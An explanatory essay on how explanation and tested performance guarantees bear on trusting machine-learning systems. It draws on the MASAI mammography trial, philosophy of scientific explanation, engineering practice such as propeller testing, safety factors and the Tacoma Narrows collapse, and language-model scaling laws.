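# Explanation and performance guarantees in judging machine-learning systems

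## What an explanation is and what a performance guarantee is

People can use explanations and performance guarantees to judge whether to rely on a machine. An explanation is an account of why a system behaves as it does and how it would behave if people changed its parts or surroundings. A performance guarantee is a claim, backed by a stated confidence or a proof, that a system meets a stated level of performance under stated conditions and assumptions. Bridges and engines usually come with a good deal of both. Machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, often come with test results but very little explanation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, separates "epistemic rigor", which establishes scientific understanding, from "operational rigor", which secures reliable performance, and argues that modern AI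 has put performance first.

Both standards come up in breast-cancer screening. In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A hospital considering adding software may ask why the software works, meaning what in an image raises its score and by what steps. It may also ask how well the software will work with its own patients, X-ray machines and radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial called MASAI that gives evidence on the second question. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or screening with AI support, and compared outcomes. In the AI-supported group, the software sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect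 cancers. The figures they published do not show what the software responds to in an image.

### What counts as an explanation

The modern debate starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which treats an explanation as a deduction. The premises are general laws and the particular circumstances, and the conclusion describes the event. The premises must be true and testable, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws. The paper's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then climbs. The glass warms and expands first, which gives the mercury more room, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew those laws and facts beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served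 as a prediction. By that standard, "the tyre blew out at speed" is an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned.

Deduction turned out to be too weak a test of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard counterexamples. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. Men who regularly take birth-control pills never get pregnant, so one can deduce that John Jones, who takes them, will not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain why. Similarly, an observer might notice that a trained model that reads scans gives high scores to most images from one clinic, and predict its scores quite well from that, without knowing what the scores depend on.

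Wesley Salmon, the philosopher who devised the pill example, concluded that an explanation has to trace the causal processes and interactions that lead to an event. Later philosophers, working mostly on biology, developed this into an account of mechanisms. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". For example, a nerve cell releases molecules, the molecules drift across a gap, and the next cell receives the signal. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses this idea to distinguish models that explain a behaviour from those that only reproduce it, such as Ptolemy's models of the planets' paths across the night sky.

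Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Craver considers even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a mere sketch, because it gives a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanisms that open and close them. His critics reply that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. The dispute matters a great deal for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, because nobody could take in an explanation that included them all.

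On James Woodward's account, a generalisation at any level of detail explains an outcome if we can use it to work out correctly how the outcome would change if someone intervened on its causes. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire because it also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The wire's colour is irrelevant because repainting the wire does not change the field. The birth-control pills are irrelevant for the same reason, since John Jones would not get pregnant without them either. Woodward adds that such generalisations hold over a range. For example, the pull of a spring grows in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until the spring gives way. Explanations therefore have limits of validity, much as guarantees do.

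Under Woodward's test, an explanation of a scan-reading model's score must show how the score would differ if conditions were different. For example, it should show whether the score would fall if a certain cluster of white specks were absent, and whether it would change if the same breast were scanned on another manufacturer's machine or if a technician had left a label in the margin.

Understanding also provides such answers, which a record of success alone does not. Hempel held that we understand an event when we see that it was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances. On Woodward's account, understanding also covers cases that nobody has observed. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the old performance figures do not settle whether the software will still work. Staff who know what the score depends on can at least reason about whether the new machines will alter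 it.

### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee names the performance it promises, the operating conditions (the range of inputs, users and surroundings in which the system is meant to work), the assumptions behind it, and the confidence or proof that supports it. For the scan reader the promise can concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software in the trial as Transpara, version 1.7.0. Written out in full, a guarantee that rests on the trial would run roughly as follows:

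> When Transpara 1.7.0 decides whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helps them detect cancer, the rate of interval cancers will be at most 1.2 times the rate under double reading without AI. This claim applies to a population-based screening programme like the Swedish one, among women with a median age of about 54. It rests on a randomised trial in which the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. It also assumes that the hospital's patients, X-ray machines and radiologists resemble those in the trial in every respect that affects the result.

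The factor of 1.2 is the margin set in the trial. The researchers would accept the new method as "non-inferior" if they could exclude a rate more than 20% higher. They found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates has an upper limit of 1.18, just inside the margin, so the guarantee holds. The evidence doesn't support a guarantee of *fewer* interval cancers, because the confidence interval also contains 1, which means no difference. Hall reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, based on 75 cases against 89, but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only.

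Before it relies on the claim, a hospital can check the conditions, such as the software version and the ages of its patients, but it cannot check the assumption about "every respect that affects the result", because nobody has listed those respects.

All these figures are averages. The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. A specificity of 98.5% means about 15 false alarms for every thousand women without cancer, but it doesn't show which women will have them. An average can also hide differences between types of cases. The gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding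 tissue.

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set. For example, it might guarantee that no change smaller than a certain size will turn an image's "suspicious" result into a "clear" one. A model can have excellent average performance and still fail this test badly. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for imperceptible alterations that cause grave errors. Random samples are good evidence about average performance but poor evidence about the worst case, because they may not include the one input that makes the model fail.

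It also matters whether a guarantee covers a model alone or the model in its setting. The 80.5% figure is for radiologists working with Transpara. Transpara by itself might do better or worse, so the guarantee would not cover a hospital that let it read scans alone. As Grote and colleagues point out, people make the decisions, using the model's predictions. A clinician also has her own evidence and judgement, and may follow or override the software's output. The usual machine-learning tests are therefore not enough to show whether a model helps clinicians decide. Ideally, one runs a randomised trial, as the Swedish researchers did.

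Reliability is the rate at which a system gives correct or acceptable outputs under given conditions. Robustness is how little a system's performance changes when the conditions change in specified ways, so a claim that a model is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the change. For example, a model that reads X-rays may be robust to a new brand of X-ray machine but not to a change in the mix of patients.

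### One standard without the other

Familiar objects show that the two standards are logically distinct.

| | People can explain it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a performance guarantee** | A standard steel beam | A drug proven in trials whose mechanism is unknown |
| **It has no performance guarantee** | A double pendulum | A trained network that nobody has tested |

Engineers have both an explanation and a performance guarantee for a steel beam. If the beam rests on a support at each end and carries a load *P* in the middle, it sags by *PL*³/(48*EI*), where *L* is the span, *E* the stiffness of the steel and *I* a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. An engineer can use this formula to predict how a change would affect the sag (doubling the span makes it eight times as large) and to certify the beam for a given load.

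The drug's place in the table depends somewhat on what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a randomised trial that shows that a drug causes recovery but not how it works. By Woodward's test, even that trial explains a little, because we can use it to answer one what-if question, which is what would have happened to these patients without the drug. It doesn't show what would happen at a much higher dose, or in patients whose bodies process the drug differently.

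A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. Newton's laws account for its motion completely, but when it swings widely nobody can guarantee where the lower tip will be a minute later, because a tiny error in measuring the starting position grows until the forecast is worthless. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted every adequate explanation to double as a prediction. The explanation of the pendulum meets this requirement in principle, since exact starting conditions would allow an exact deduction, but in practice nobody has them. Some guarantees are still possible, such as that the tip will never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the two rods. Any verdict of "explained" or "guaranteed" therefore has to name the behaviour in question.

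### How a model is trained and tested, and why it is opaque

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, describes the common method, supervised learning. Developers collect examples paired with the right answers, such as mammograms with a record of whether each woman had cancer. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure changes the parameters step by step to reduce a measure of error on the examples. The result can fall short in several ways. There may be no setting of the parameters that matches the true relation between image and disease. The examples are only a sample of the images that exist. The procedure may also settle on parameters that are better than similar settings but not the best possible.

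A good score on the training examples proves little, because a flexible function can fit their accidents as well as their patterns. This is overfitting. Grote and colleagues give the extreme case: train a deep neural network on pure noise and it will fit the noise beautifully, then fail on anything new. Developers therefore set some data aside and measure the finished model on those, which makes a held-out test. Suppose that the test cases are a random sample from some population, and call the model's accuracy the probability that it is right about a new case from the same population. Then the test supports a guarantee of this form:

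Before anyone draws the sample, there is a probability of less than ε that the model's success rate on it will differ from the model's accuracy by more than δ.

A larger test set allows a smaller δ or a smaller ε. An unlucky sample can still give a misleading result, but this is improbable. The guarantee holds only if two conditions are met. First, the developers must not have used the test data to choose the model, which is why Grote and colleagues insist that a test set can be used only once. Second, the cases the model is used on must come from the same population as the test cases. A difference between the two populations is called a distribution shift.

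Statistical learning theory, the mathematical theory of such guarantees, can also guarantee a model's performance from its training score if the developers searched a sufficiently limited family of functions. Straight lines are such a family, because moving one data point hardly changes the best-fitting line, whereas it may greatly change the best-fitting fifth-degree curve. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, increasingly uses families with no such limit, and for these, Grote and colleagues write, the theory yields no interesting guarantee. A useful guarantee for these models therefore has to come from the held-out test.

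The finished network is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output, even when nothing about it is secret. Nguyen points out that a neural network is fully specified in mathematics and code, which gives people who study it an advantage over physicists, whose equations only model the material things they study. Anyone who has the file can recompute every output. But the file holds millions or even trillions of parameters, and the computation nests many nonlinear functions inside one another. Nor can people look up a rule about white specks, because no programmer wrote one.

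A well-tested scan reader thus belongs in the same cell of the table as the unexplained drug, but whether it can stay there is an open question. Its guarantee depends on the hospital resembling the trial in every respect that affects the result. Anyone who knows which respects those are already knows something about what the model's output depends on, which is the beginning of an explanation in Woodward's sense. Grote and colleagues take this concern seriously. A model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings, such as notes that staff made in the margins of medical images. Inspecting the model is one way to find out. Yet they also allow that searching for inner reasons may be a distraction if the test data represent the conditions of use and people put the right safeguards around the model. The hospital could test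 the software again on its own patients, and again whenever something changed, but it would have to notice the change and judge whether it mattered.

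## How engineers design under constraints with incomplete explanations

A hospital that relies on a well-tested scan reader it cannot explain is in a position familiar to engineers. People dammed rivers and built ships, bridges and aircraft before anyone had a full theory of how water, steel or air behaves, and they developed methods for doing so fairly safely. William Wulf, a computer scientist who then headed the US National Academy of Engineering, described engineering in *The Image of Engineering* (1999) as "design under constraint". Engineers try to solve a real problem within constraints such as cost, weight, size, environmental impact, reliability, safety, and ease of manufacture and repair.

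Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river. The purpose is fixed, but the limits on the design conflict. A deeper girder makes the bridge stiffer but leaves less room for boats. A thin deck saves steel but bounces when a crowd walks across it. A stiffer and lighter material might solve both problems but exceed the budget. The engineer turns the purpose and the limits into a specification, a precise statement of what the bridge must do, such as carry a crowd of a given weight without sagging more than a given distance.

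Many designs may meet the specification, and the engineer needs only one. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking an option that meets every requirement instead of searching for the best one. Wulf also wants the solution to satisfy all the constraints elegantly, but an elegant solution need not be the best possible one.

### What scientists and engineers aim at

In a paper for the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Philosophy of Engineering* (2010), the philosopher Peter Lipton compared scientists, who end up with a theory, with engineers, who end up with an artefact. Francis Bacon had distinguished "light", the understanding of nature, from "fruit", the power to anticipate and control it, and on the simplest view engineers want only the fruit. The aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for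 Design* (2001), similarly holds that the goal of science is knowledge, while the goal of engineering is practice, meaning design, manufacture and operation, though engineers also produce plenty of knowledge along the way.

A general theory should hold in every case it covers, so one clear counterexample refutes it. But engineers also test particular objects, and Lipton points out that one object's failure on one occasion does not imply that similar objects will fail. Engineers also have to judge how likely the next prediction is to come true. For Karl Popper, a hypothesis's record of passing severe tests is no guide to the next case, so Lipton concludes that a strict follower of Popper cannot make sense of applied science. Every performance guarantee involves a judgement about future cases.

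*Is this a science problem, or an engineering problem?* argues that having more possible answers leaves a scientist less certain which theory is right but gives an engineer more freedom in choosing a design.

Lipton doubts, however, that engineers can leave the search for truth to scientists, because knowing how nature works is a very good means of building things that work. He suggests that the two groups may want different truths, with scientists caring more about underlying entities and idealised systems, and engineers more about observable outcomes and real-world processes.

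In the same volume, the computer scientist Tony Hoare stresses that both professions ask the same questions: what a thing does, how it works, why it works and how anyone can be sure of the answers. Hoare says engineers have a theory of bridges good enough to calculate in advance that a design will survive the highest winds it is likely to meet. Programmers often have to run their own programs to find out what the programs do. In much of engineering, theory covers only part of the problem, and engineers have had to find ways to work around the rest.

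### Parameter variation

In 1916 aircraft designers had no dependable way to calculate how well a propeller would perform. One method treats each slice of a blade as a small wing and adds up the forces. It needs corrections, for example because the parts of a propeller disturb each other's airflow. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Stanford engineers William Durand and Everett Lesley compared this method with their own measurements and judged the corrections far from satisfactory.

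Their measurements came from a method that Vincenti later made famous among historians as parameter variation. In this method, an engineer repeatedly measures a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define its shape or its conditions of use. According to *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, Smeaton had already used it on waterwheels and windmills in the eighteenth century.

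Durand and Lesley began by describing a propeller's shape with a handful of quantities, such as the twist of the blades, and made models in families that differed in those quantities. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* covers the first 48 models, and Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, puts the total at 125 over ten years. The experimenters mounted each model in a wind tunnel, kept the wind nearly constant (usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour) and ran the propeller at different speeds of rotation. They measured the thrust *T*, which is the propeller's forward pull, and the torque *Q*, which is the twisting effort needed to keep it turning. These give the efficiency:

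> efficiency = *TV* / (2π*nQ*)

Here *V* is the speed of the wind and *n* is the number of turns per second. The top line is the useful power the propeller delivers, and the bottom line is the power the motor supplies.

To apply the results to a full-size propeller of diameter *D*, an engineer compares the ratio *V*/(*nD*), which is the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. Two propellers with the same shape and the same ratio meet the air at the same angles, so they should be about equally efficient. A three-foot model that turns 1,400 times a minute in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has a ratio of 0.84. A nine-foot propeller turning at the same rate has that ratio when the aeroplane flies at 120 miles an hour. A designer who knew the aeroplane's speed and engine power could therefore use the measured curves to pick a suitable shape. Painter reports that aircraft engineers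 used the data for many years.

The ratio does not account for the speed of the blade tips. In this example, the model's tips travel around the circle at about 220 feet per second and the full-size propeller's at about 660, more than half the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. Crowley and Mixson (1927), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, measured full-size propellers on an aeroplane and found efficiencies consistently lower than in model tests. They thought the higher tip speeds were probably the main reason. The wind-tunnel data were still useful, but designers could not assume they held for fast propellers.

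Durand and Lesley's data also complicate the idea that engineers had performance without explanation, because the data provide a shallow explanation with a limited range. The propeller curves partly pass Woodward's test, since they show how efficiency would change if a designer increased the twist of the blades or slowed the engine. They do not show why it would change, or what would happen if a designer changed something that the experimenters did not vary.

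The rest of the machine can be one of those conditions. In the late 1920s the US government's aeronautics laboratory at Langley developed a cowling, a metal shroud that reduced an aircraft engine's drag and improved its cooling. It raised the speed of a test aircraft from 118 to 137 miles an hour. But Hansen writes in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* that it would have worked much less well on certain other aircraft of the time, because its effect depended on the shape of the aeroplane behind it. Each type of aircraft needed its own version.

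### The factor of safety

Measured values and formulas are always somewhat wrong. Engineers allow for this with a factor of safety, the ratio of the load a part should be able to bear to the load they expect it to bear.

Consider a steel rod that has to hold up a load of 50 kilonewtons, the weight of about five tonnes. The engineer knows roughly how far each figure in the calculation could be off:

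| Quantity | Expected value | Worst value in the error range |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 50 kN | 65 kN, if users overload it by 30% |
| Strength of the steel | 250 N/mm² | 225 N/mm², in a batch 10% below standard |
| Stress in the rod | As the formula predicts | 15% higher, if the load hangs off-centre |

With the expected values, the rod needs a cross-section of 50,000 / 250 = 200 mm². If every error is at its worst at once, it needs 65,000 × 1.15 / 225, or about 332 mm². The ratio is 1.66, so any factor of safety above 1.66 covers the whole error range. An engineer who chooses a factor of 2 will specify a rod of 400 mm², which is 23 mm thick instead of 16 mm. Even in the worst case, this leaves about 20% to spare.

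With a large enough margin, the engineer needs to know only how large the errors can get, not why one batch of steel is weaker than another or which users will overload the rod. The margin here takes twice as much steel as the expected values require, which matters when weight is one of the competing limits. Aircraft rules generally require a factor of only 1.5, and manufacturers make up for the thinner margin with closer control of materials and loads. Knowing more about the rod would also allow a smaller margin. If better inspection and better data cut the errors in the example to 15% for the load and 5% each for the strength and the formula, the factor needed falls to 1.15 × 1.05 / 0.95, or 1.27.

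### Heuristics

Billy Vaughn Koen, a mechanical engineer, regarded the factor of safety as one heuristic among many. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps solve a problem but comes with no proof that it will work. Hammack and Anderson, in *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding* (2022), quote Koen's definition of the engineering method as the use of heuristics to make the best change possible in a poorly understood situation with the available resources. Koen's other examples include putting resources into the weakest part of a design and freezing the design at some point in a project. Heuristics can contradict one another, and engineers choose between them according to the circumstances. Koen also counted the laws of physics as heuristics when engineers use them in design, although Hammack and Anderson rate scientific knowledge as a better heuristic than rules from trial and error.

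An engineer following Koen's method chooses a rule that has worked in similar cases, tries it, checks the result against the goal and the remaining resources, and then keeps the rule, changes it or switches to another. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer, made new enzymes this way. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and she wanted one that would still break down milk protein in a harsh industrial solvent. An enzyme is a chain of roughly 500 units, each one of about 20 kinds, so there are around 20⁵⁰⁰ possible chains, and nobody could calculate which would work. Arnold made mutated copies of a natural enzyme, tested them in the solvent, kept the best and mutated it again. After ten rounds, in stronger and stronger solvent, she had an enzyme that worked in the solvent almost as well as the original worked in water.

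Some scientists objected that this was not science because it did not explain how proteins function. Arnold replied that she wanted useful results quickly. When she accepted the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2018, she said that explaining how her evolved enzymes work was still a struggle. But her method does require a reliable test. She could discard the failures because she could measure whether an enzyme digested the protein.

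### The dispute about engineering knowledge

Philosophers and historians disagree about what kind of knowledge engineers have. One view is that engineering is applied science, in which engineers use what scientists discover about the world. Hammack and Anderson argue against this view with cases in which the artefact came before the science. Manufacturers spun rayon while chemists were still trying to understand long molecules, and an engineer built a photocopier around glassy selenium some thirty years before scientists fully understood why light makes the material conduct. An article in TR News (1986) goes further and compares engineers' need for modern scientific theories to poets' need for linguists' hypotheses. This comparison surely understates how much microchip designers need such theories.

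Another view is that engineers have an autonomous body of knowledge, and its best-known support comes from Vincenti's studies of aeronautics. Tomar (2026), in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, reviews the debate and reports that its participants have not fully made the case for autonomy. Wybo Houkes, a philosopher of technology, observes that writers mostly assume it on the grounds that engineers seek usefulness and scientists seek truth. Sven Ove Hansson objects that different goals do not guarantee different kinds of knowledge. A cook and a chemist, for example, have different goals but may both know that vinegar dissolves limescale.

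Tomar looks for the difference between engineering and science in the structure of their theories, using the flow of water as an example. An ideal, frictionless theory predicts that water leaves a hole in a tank at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *h* is the depth of the water and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Less water comes out than this suggests, so engineers multiply the result by a measured coefficient, roughly 0.6 for a sharp-edged hole. For a hole of 100 cm² under five metres of water, the ideal theory gives 99 litres a second and the corrected rule about 60. Tomar argues that such coefficients have a meaning in terms of measurements but not in the underlying theory. The engineer's combined account therefore covers more cases than the scientist's theory but explains them less well. Tomar admits that this gap is a matter of degree and is small in fields such as electric circuits,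 so it hardly separates engineering knowledge as a whole from science.

Mieke Boon, another philosopher of science, distinguishes engineering from the engineering sciences. Her *In Defense of Engineering Sciences* (2011) describes the latter as scientific research aimed at use. Their practitioners build models of materials, processes and devices to understand them, and other people use the models to reason about designs. An experiment that Vincenti ran in the 1940s fits her description well.

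A new theory of supersonic flight predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest line lay far forward. Vincenti and his colleagues tested one wing with this line 20% of the way back from the front edge and another with it halfway back. The first wing had more drag. The theory ignored friction, so they coated the wings with a liquid that dries more slowly where the air flows smoothly. Air flowed smoothly over only about a quarter of the first wing's surface, compared with three quarters of the second's. The same change in pressure that reduced one kind of drag had made the flow turbulent, which increased the drag from friction.

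Vincenti's team worked as scientists do, but to help designers. The case favours Boon's view over strict autonomy, at least for research of this kind. The case also shows how an explanation can mislead a designer. The theory gave a sound reason why one part of the drag should fall, but a designer who relied on it alone would have chosen the worse wing.

### What a margin leaves out

Hoare claims that engineers can calculate whether a bridge will survive the wind, but they can show only that it will pass every test they have envisaged. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed in a way its designers had not envisaged. It opened in July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres and a deck only 12 metres wide, stiffened by shallow solid girders. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck began to twist from side to side, and within hours the main span broke up and fell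 into the water.

The designers had followed accepted practice, which treated wind as a steady sideways push. That push grows with the square of the wind's speed, so a 40-mile-an-hour wind counted as mild, with only about a sixth of the force of a 100-mile-an-hour wind. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff, who investigated the collapse for the US government, found in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist the static forces that designers usually considered. A motion that engineers call flutter destroyed it. When the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around itself, and the altered flow pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. In each cycle the air put more energy into the twisting than the structure could absorb, so the twisting grew.

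The designers had planned for the wind's steady push. A larger factor of safety would have covered a stronger push, but it would not have led them to check for flutter. Extra steel might have helped by making the deck stiffer, but only by luck, and a stronger deck of similar shape and stiffness could still have twisted. Wind had already shaken lighter suspension bridges to pieces in the nineteenth century, but the profession did not expect it to do the same to a structure this large. Engineers afterwards tested models of the replacement bridge in a wind tunnel and gave it a deep, open truss.

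Engineers had misjudged a jump in size before. In 1907 a railway bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed 74 workers. According to Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch*, a reporter who studied the wreck for an engineering journal found excellent material and good workmanship. He doubted the design of the parts under compression, which were much larger than those in ordinary bridges.

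In both disasters, experience with smaller structures gave false reassurance. A margin covers only the kinds of error that its designer has in view. Any unused margin, like the spare 20% in the steel rod, may also absorb a surprise that acts like extra load or missing strength, but it doesn't protect against decades of rust unless somebody has thought of rust. According to National Academies Press' *Engineering in an Increasingly Complex Society*, the historian Eugene Ferguson remembered being taught as a student to begin a design by drawing a circle around the system and controlling whatever crosses it. The method depends on knowing what can cross the circle.

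The confidence interval in the Swedish screening trial is limited in the same way. It accounts for the chance assignment of women to groups, but not for the effect of a new model of X-ray machine.

### Is machine learning engineering in this sense?

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, gave a sceptical answer in his essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, which dates from about 2018. He defines engineering as applying well-characterised methods to well-characterised practical problems to get well-characterised practical solutions, and he goes through the three requirements:

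- *Methods.* People understand few AI methods well.
- *Problems.* Researchers mostly work on toy problems, and companies on practical problems that are poorly defined.
- *Solutions.* A company may be able to say that its advertisements get 0.73% more clicks, but if it does not know quite why, the gain might disappear the next day.

Chapman grants that some AI work passes. He adds that once engineers can use a method routinely, people stop calling it AI. But he concludes that "AI" in ordinary use means software that might be amazing and that nobody understands, and that this is not engineering. (Machine-learning researchers were having a similar argument at the time about whether their field was "alchemy".)

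The essay predates today's large language models, and its second and third complaints are now dated. Reading mammograms is a practical problem with a clear measure of success, and a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women has characterised a solution better than most engineering products are characterised. The first complaint is less dated, because nobody can yet say in detail how a large network arrives at its outputs.

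But Chapman sometimes treats "well-characterised" as though it meant "explained", which the history of engineering does little to support. Durand and Lesley characterised propellers very well without a dependable theory of them. Chapman's worry about the advertisements is still reasonable, because a company that doesn't know why clicks went up doesn't know which changes would bring them down again. Propeller designers were better off because Durand and Lesley had varied the conditions one by one and recorded the results. Whether machine learning counts as engineering therefore depends partly on whether its practitioners have tested their systems in the same way.

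### Scaling laws as design rules

They have done so most thoroughly for the size of language models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its developers measure its error with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a model before anyone trains it. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

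> loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the error that would remain even with an unlimitedly large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly.

The procedure is parameter variation, and developers use the result to design under constraint. Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the model's size, *N*, times the amount of training text, *D*. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer who makes the model larger therefore has to train it on less text. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion pieces of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. For a model a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion pieces with a similar amount of computation, the formula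 gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller model and named it Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most of the tasks they tried.

The coefficients have no deeper justification than the 0.6 for water leaving a tank, and they can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data in 2024 and found that the published curve did not fit it well. Even so, developers have extrapolated successfully over long ranges. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

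However, people who rely on a model seldom care about its loss. They want to know whether it will write correct code or answer medical questions, and research is mixed on how well developers can predict that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as the loss falls. Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, it improved abruptly, got worse or showed no clear trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

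Schaeffer and colleagues' *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) gives one reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model gets a question right only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than each wrong answer on offer. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 25%. A larger model that gives them 33% and 36% gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To predict the score, a developer would have to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers change with model size, which the average prediction error over all kinds of text does not reveal.

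Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They fitted accuracy on well-known benchmarks directly to the amount of computation, without using the loss. A simple curve described the results well for models of up to 17 billion parameters when the ratio of training text to parameters was fixed. The two findings are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues kept to one family of models, as Durand and Lesley did with propellers, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked across many tasks and set-ups.

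Planning a training run is engineering by the standard of the propeller tests. Developers have varied the relevant quantities, and they know fairly well where the resulting formula holds. Predicting what the trained model will be able to do meets that standard only for some tasks. A developer could add a margin to a predicted score if the size of the errors were known, as it is for the steel rod. But nobody knows how large the margin should be on a task where performance may jump or fall without warning, so the developer has to train the model and then measure what it can do.

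## The view that tested reliability is enough

If developers can find out what a large model does only by measuring it, perhaps good enough measurement is all people need before they rely on it. Several philosophers defend this view. They allow that explanations can be useful but hold that a person can be justified in relying on a model nobody can explain, as long as the right kind of testing has shown that it is reliable for the task.

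### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for this view in 2019, in response to critics who think doctors should not act on a machine's output if the machine cannot supply a justification for it. London grants that structural engineers can usually justify their decisions, because they know which features of a site, a material and a design affect whether a bridge will stand. But doctors have never had such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors are entitled to prescribe these drugs because there is good evidence that the drugs help.

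Medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer, and dying more often, than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had a reason to expect each one to work. London concludes that in medicine the result of a careful trial is often better founded than the theory offered to explain it. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss diseases it could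 have found, and may gain little from understanding the model.

These examples are strong evidence against accepting an explanation in place of a trial, but weaker evidence against asking for both. London responds that people who can see a model's associations may draw the wrong lesson from them. He discusses models trained on pneumonia patients' records, which ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and this extra care lowered their risk. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and correct. London replies that the ranking correctly predicted patients' relative risk of death under the usual care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it for a different task, such as deciding who needs intensive care. He recommends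 stating exactly what task a model is for, testing it on that task against the existing standard of care, and discouraging other uses until somebody has tested those too.

London's rule would have protected the patients with asthma. But a hospital that did not know how the model treated asthma could have discovered the danger only by trying out the new use, and some patients might have died in the process.

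### The charge of a double standard

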